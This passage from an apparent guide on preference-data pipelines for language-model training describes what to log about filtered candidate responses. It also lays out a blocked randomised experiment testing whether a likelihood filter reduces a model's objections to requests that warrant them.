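The added candidates should also include intermediate responses. Pukdee and colleagues found that choosing the best of a larger number of candidates makes each comparison more decisive but concentrates the comparisons on fewer responses. They recommend more candidates per prompt when labels are scarce and fewer when generating responses is the main cost. A dataset with only bare scripts and firm objections would similarly lack the responses in between, and scripts with warnings could fill that gap.

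### What to log

A developer who wants to know what a filter removed needs records of discarded responses as well as kept ones. For each candidate, the log should contain:

- the prompt, its type and its chance of selection;
- the model version, any added instruction, the temperature, top-p and length limit;
- the length of the response and its log-probability under the frozen reference policy, given the ordinary prompt without any added instruction;
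- the behaviour that the classifier assigned, the classifier's version and any failure to classify;
- the decision at each step, the reason for it and the chance of passing that step;
- for labelled pairs, the order on the screen, the annotator's anonymous number, the instructions, and the label or a note that the annotator skipped the pair.

The last two items make it possible to weight the responses later. If the pipeline keeps a random one in 50 of the responses above a perplexity cap, and a quota then selects one in four of those, each surviving response has an inclusion probability of one in 200. If storing every discarded text is too expensive, the developer can store counts for each behaviour and the full text of a random sample.

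A table made from this log, with one row per behaviour and one column per step, would show where objections disappear. If they are missing from the samples, more sampling helps. If they fail the filter, a different threshold helps. If they reach annotators but lose to other responses, the annotators' instructions may need attention.

### A randomised test of one filter

The log can't show how the filter affects the trained model. A randomised version of the earlier comparison, between filtered pairs and an equally large random sample, can test the filter's effect on objections. The numbers below are only a starting point.

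1. Before training, define an objection and choose the main outcome, such as the rate of objections on new requests that warrant one. Also choose a set of similar requests that don't.
2. Label 20,000 pairs without a likelihood filter, using the designs above to make sure that at least 1,000 compare an objection with a script.
3. Divide the prompts at random into ten blocks with roughly equal numbers of these 1,000 pairs.
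4. Make three training sets of equal size from each block. The first contains the pairs that pass the filter. The second is a random selection from the whole block. The third contains the pairs that pass plus all the comparisons with an objection, with other pairs removed at random to keep the size equal.
5. Train one copy of the model on each set, with the same starting weights and settings. This takes 30 training runs.
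6. Have judges who don't know which set trained which copy count the objections in about 2,300 answers from each.
7. Subtract the rates within each block and average the differences over the ten blocks.

If the copies trained on filtered pairs object less often than those trained on random selections, the filter has reduced objections. The third set helps to explain why. If training on it restores objections without making them more frequent on harmless requests, the developer can keep the filter and exempt this behaviour from it.

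With ten blocks, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 0.7 standard deviations on either side of the average difference. If the differences between blocks have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the test can detect an effect of about a point. With five blocks, the interval would extend 1.2 points on either side. Lyu and Rahmani found a standard deviation of only 0.3 points in one refusal rate over five training runs, but all five used the same pairs, so runs on different blocks would probably vary more.

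The developer should decide in advance how large a loss of objections would be acceptable. Otherwise, a confidence interval that includes zero could mean either that the filter is harmless or that the test was too small to detect the harm.
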